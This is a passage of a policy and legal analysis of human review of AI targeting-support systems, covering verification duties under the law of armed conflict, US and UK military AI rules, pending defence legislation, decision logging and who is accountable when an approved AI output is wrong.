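Nobody has to attack a target because software has proposed it. Verification is therefore better judged by what the command could have done to check the particular target it attacked than by whether it could have checked the whole list. On that reading, a command with a long queue should attack fewer targets rather than check each one less thoroughly. The point is unsettled, and a commander would have a stronger case for less thorough checks if the enemy had set the pace.

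### What an attacker may infer from an error rate

The law does not set a percentage of certainty that a commander must reach before attacking, but some cases are still easy to decide. In the earlier example, 48 percent of the vehicles that the detector marked as launchers were launchers, so without other evidence a marked vehicle was slightly more likely to be an ordinary lorry. No reasonable commander could attack on the basis of the mark alone.

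A higher figure is harder to judge. Suppose a system is right about 90 of every 100 buildings it marks as military, and new images would expose eight of the ten mistakes. A commander who attacks all 100 without getting those images knows that about ten will be wrong, though not which ones. The law tolerates honest mistakes only if the attacker has taken feasible precautions, and this commander has skipped a precaution that would have prevented most of the mistakes. If no further check is possible, the commander still has to decide whether the evidence on each building is good enough, and the system's average accuracy can't settle that, as with Lavender's list.

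What the commander knew also matters. According to Woodcock and Dorsey, an attack based on intelligence known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than an accident. The same reasoning could apply to a model with known faults. If an evaluator has reported that most of a detector's night-time marks are wrong, a commander who relies on those marks alone cannot later claim that an error was unexpected.

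This could give commands a reason not to measure error rates. The legal test that Woodcock and Dorsey describe removes part of that incentive, because it covers what a commander should have known as well as what the commander knew. A command that uses a tool to choose targets and never asks how often the tool is wrong has overlooked an obvious question. But criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness, so a state can breach its duty to verify a target without any individual having committed a war crime.

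### American rules: weapons but not advice

US targeting doctrine makes vetting by the intelligence agencies optional, but doctrine cannot reduce the legal duty. If vetting was practicable and nothing else would have resolved a doubt about the target, skipping it could break the law even though doctrine allowed it. Vetting a target does not prove compliance either, since the vetters may only have reread an old database entry.

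The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. According to the Department of War, it requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A missile that selects its own target has to meet the directive's requirements, but a program that wrongly puts a warehouse on a target list does not, even though an ordinary missile may then destroy the warehouse. Policymakers have paid less attention to such programs on the presumption that a person still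 makes the decision. The paper calls this presumption flawed because the software has already narrowed the options by the time the person sees them.

One proposal would extend the directive to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, and the Pentagon would have to keep logs and conduct a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". The proposal would close the gap in written policy, but its effect would depend on what counts as a careful review. If the rule set no minimum standard, a command could comply by spending 20 seconds on each target.

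The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No update is publicly known as of early December. The memorandum does not specifically require the update to cover decision-support systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, so even the directive's existing scope is in dispute.

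Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with external regulators. Its accountability clause makes commanders answer for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention checking targets. Other clauses, which are more relevant to checking AI outputs, call for rigorous testing, standard test methods and a curriculum that covers the limitations of current AI.

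Policies also need enforcement. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon weapons and projects that use AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems.

### What Congress has and has not passed

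Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. This could improve the evidence about a model's error rate, but the section does not regulate how people review each output.

The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require covered systems to:

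- allow human supervision and intervention
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's independent test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The same year's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

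The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 directive into law, limiting how far the Pentagon could loosen it. But if the law also copied the directive's scope, it would leave the same gap for decision support. Whether the record-keeping rule applied to Maven would also depend on the definition of a covered system.

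None of this binds the Pentagon yet. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence authorization bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be a text negotiated between the two chambers, but it is still a bill. The Senate committee's AI rules will become law only if both chambers pass a text that includes them and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

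### British policy and the 2023 declaration

Britain's JSP 936 has a wider scope than the American directive. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers tools that summarise reports as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice, so the training is compulsory, but the extra expert check on risky decisions is only recommended.

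Even the compulsory parts allow for delay. In its cover note, the ministry calls the policy an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished in November 2024. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. The ministry committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, so this version was due for review by November 2026.

Compliance with JSP 936 depends on how a system works and how people control it, with "meaningful human control" as the underlying principle. The policy does not list permitted or forbidden systems. Müller and colleagues cite a critic who calls this "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and finds meaningful control lacking. A focus on process is reasonable for checking outputs, since the same detector can be safe with one review procedure and dangerous with another. But a project can follow every step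 and still give its reviewers too little time.

The international commitment that most directly addresses reviewers is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This covers commanders as well as analysts. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no test of whether the training works. A state could meet the commitment with a short warning that AI makes mistakes, although a similar warning did not help Australian trainees use correct labels.

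The table shows how these instruments treat the main checks.

| Check | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible verification that a target is military | Obligatory | Article 57; customary law |
| Validation of each candidate target (US) | Obligatory under doctrine | 2018 joint targeting manual |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies (US) | Optional | 2018 joint targeting manual |
| Realistic testing of autonomous weapons (US) | Obligatory | Directive 3000.09 |
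| Realistic testing of decision-support software (US) | Outside the directive | Other testing rules may apply |
| Training and supervision of staff who use AI (UK) | Obligatory | JSP 936 |
| Extra expert check before a risky decision (UK) | Recommended | JSP 936 |
| Training against automation bias | Political commitment | 2023 declaration |
| Minimum review time, sample size or maximum error rate | No rule in these instruments | None |

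The last row covers much of what determines whether a review catches errors. A headquarters has to set those figures itself.

### Records that make a decision reviewable

Commanders are legally judged on the information available to them at the time, so a record has to preserve that information. If a database listed a building as a barracks and somebody corrects the entry to a clinic after a strike, investigators still need to see the original entry, and a link to the live one would show only the correction.

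| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version and date of each source | How old the evidence was and whether newer evidence existed |
| Model and software version | Whether tests covered it and which other outputs may share a fault |
| Output exactly as displayed | Whether the reviewer could see a caveat or warning |
| Sources opened and time spent | Whether a real check was possible |
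| Changes made | What the review altered |
| Reasons in the reviewer's own words | What the reviewer believed and on what evidence |
| Open objections and skipped checks | What doubts reached the approver |
| Approver, time and authority | Who made the decision |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose keeping the model's written reasoning. This can help an evaluator find a fault, but it may not match how the model reached its answer, so they suggest that purchasing rules require the reasoning to be faithful as well as readable. The record would still cover only the model's work and not the reviewer's.

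A log can show that someone approved a target without showing that they checked it first. Suppose two analysts each approve a target at 02:14, one after comparing images for six minutes and the other without opening any. If the log stores only a name, a time and the word "approved", the entries will not show this difference. Recording which images were open helps, but an analyst could leave an image on the screen for six minutes while talking on the telephone.

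Logs are better evidence that a check did not happen than that it was done carefully. A reviewer who approves 400 targets in a 12-hour shift spends an average of at most 108 seconds on each. If the log shows that the reviewer opened the original image for only 30 of them, the reviewer did not examine the other 370 images in that system. The log does not show how carefully the reviewer examined the 30.

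The software can require reviewers to record a detail they could learn only from the source, as evidence that they checked it. A note such as "Two gates, no guards, children's play area behind the north wall" is specific enough for an assessor to compare with the image later, whereas "Reviewed and agreed" could be written about any target. Reviewers could not write such detailed notes for hundreds of targets a shift, so the requirement would suit the most dangerous ones. For the rest, planted errors can test whether reviewers are checking.

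The purpose of the log affects what people write in it. If reviewers expect investigators to use every entry against them, they may write "all available evidence considered" and leave out their doubts. A repository of near misses, like the one in the Senate committee's bill, has the same problem. An analyst who almost approved a clinic as a target has useful information about the software, but will probably report the mistake only if doing so won't end their career.

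### Who answers for a wrong output that somebody approved

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever person or program made the mistake. The dispute is over who is responsible within the state and among its suppliers.

A case from before modern AI shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check the target did not have the embassy's correct location. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign found that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had supplied the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

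An AI system adds more people to such a chain. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that it becomes harder to trace what information was available, who ignored it and how they reached a judgment. In their view, this makes legal responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it.

The case for blaming the operator is strongest when the operator could have checked the output but did not. An analyst who approves a crane as a missile launcher has failed at the job if they had ten minutes and the original image but did not look at it, but had no fair chance to do the job if they had only 20 seconds and no image.

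Commanders can refuse a strike, ask which checks are missing and see unresolved objections, so they are the natural people to answer for going ahead despite a known doubt. Holding them responsible is harder to justify if the warning never reached them, unless they should have made sure it would. Making one person accountable for each engagement, as has been proposed, would make the responsible commander easy to identify, but it could also leave that person answering for a database they do not control.

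The institution sets the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the age of the data it will accept. If it gives 20 people the work of 333, errors are predictable whoever is on shift. Military justice deals mainly with individuals, so the institution's responsibility may lead only to a critical report. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that, to prevent another failure after Minab, the law of armed conflict requires learning and reform, which only the institution can carry out.

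Suppliers know most about how a model was built, but not always how a unit uses it. American policy has reduced their say over how their models are used. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and took coercive action against Anthropic when the company refused to remove certain safeguards. The June memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval. A government that takes this control has a weaker case for blaming a supplier when a commander uses a model outside its tested conditions.

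Suppliers remain responsible if they overstate a model's accuracy or hide a known fault. A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives US military contractors a defence against lawsuits over designs that the government approved, but only if they warned the government of dangers that they knew about and it did not. It is unclear how courts would apply this defence to a model that changes every month. A contract can reduce the uncertainty by requiring the supplier to report known errors and every update.

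These responsibilities can overlap. Suppose a supplier conceals that its detector fails at night, an institution skips its own tests, and an analyst approves a false night-time detection without opening the image. Each could have prevented the error, and finding one at fault does not clear the others.

### Accuracy or somebody to blame

Some critics think rules on human approval serve the wrong purpose. Plummer (2025) argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that if lawyers and compliance officers define trustworthy AI, the Pentagon will invest in explainability and "some version of human-in-the-loop assurance". Plummer writes that such investments are more likely to ensure that someone can be blamed when things go wrong than to help win wars.

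Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If the rule requires an officer's signature, and hurried officers catch two of the errors, 48 wrong targets go ahead, each approved by a named officer. If the rule instead requires a second, independent source, and that source exposes 30 errors, 20 wrong targets go ahead. A command that could enforce only one of these rules would prevent more deaths by requiring the second source, although signatures would make it easier to assign blame.

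Plummer would instead make operators' trust the decisive standard. Before a system entered production or operational use, its users would assess whether it works with poor communications, reduces their mental workload and fails gracefully. These tests are useful, and operators may notice problems that a laboratory misses. But trust is a poor substitute for measured accuracy, because a tool that operators like could pass this assessment and still mislabel schools. The West Point cadets showed the problem when they relied more on advisers described as "extensively tested".

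Accountability also has value beyond punishment. A commander who expects to explain a strike may ask for a newer image beforehand, and the families of people killed by mistake have a claim to know who decided. The threat of blame improves accuracy only if it falls on someone who can act on it. An analyst cannot hire more reviewers or slow the pace of targeting, so a rule meant to prevent errors has to bind the officers who can. Such a rule might prohibit a strike on a fixed site until someone has checked the site against evidence no older than a set limit, and require the commander to give a reason for any exception.
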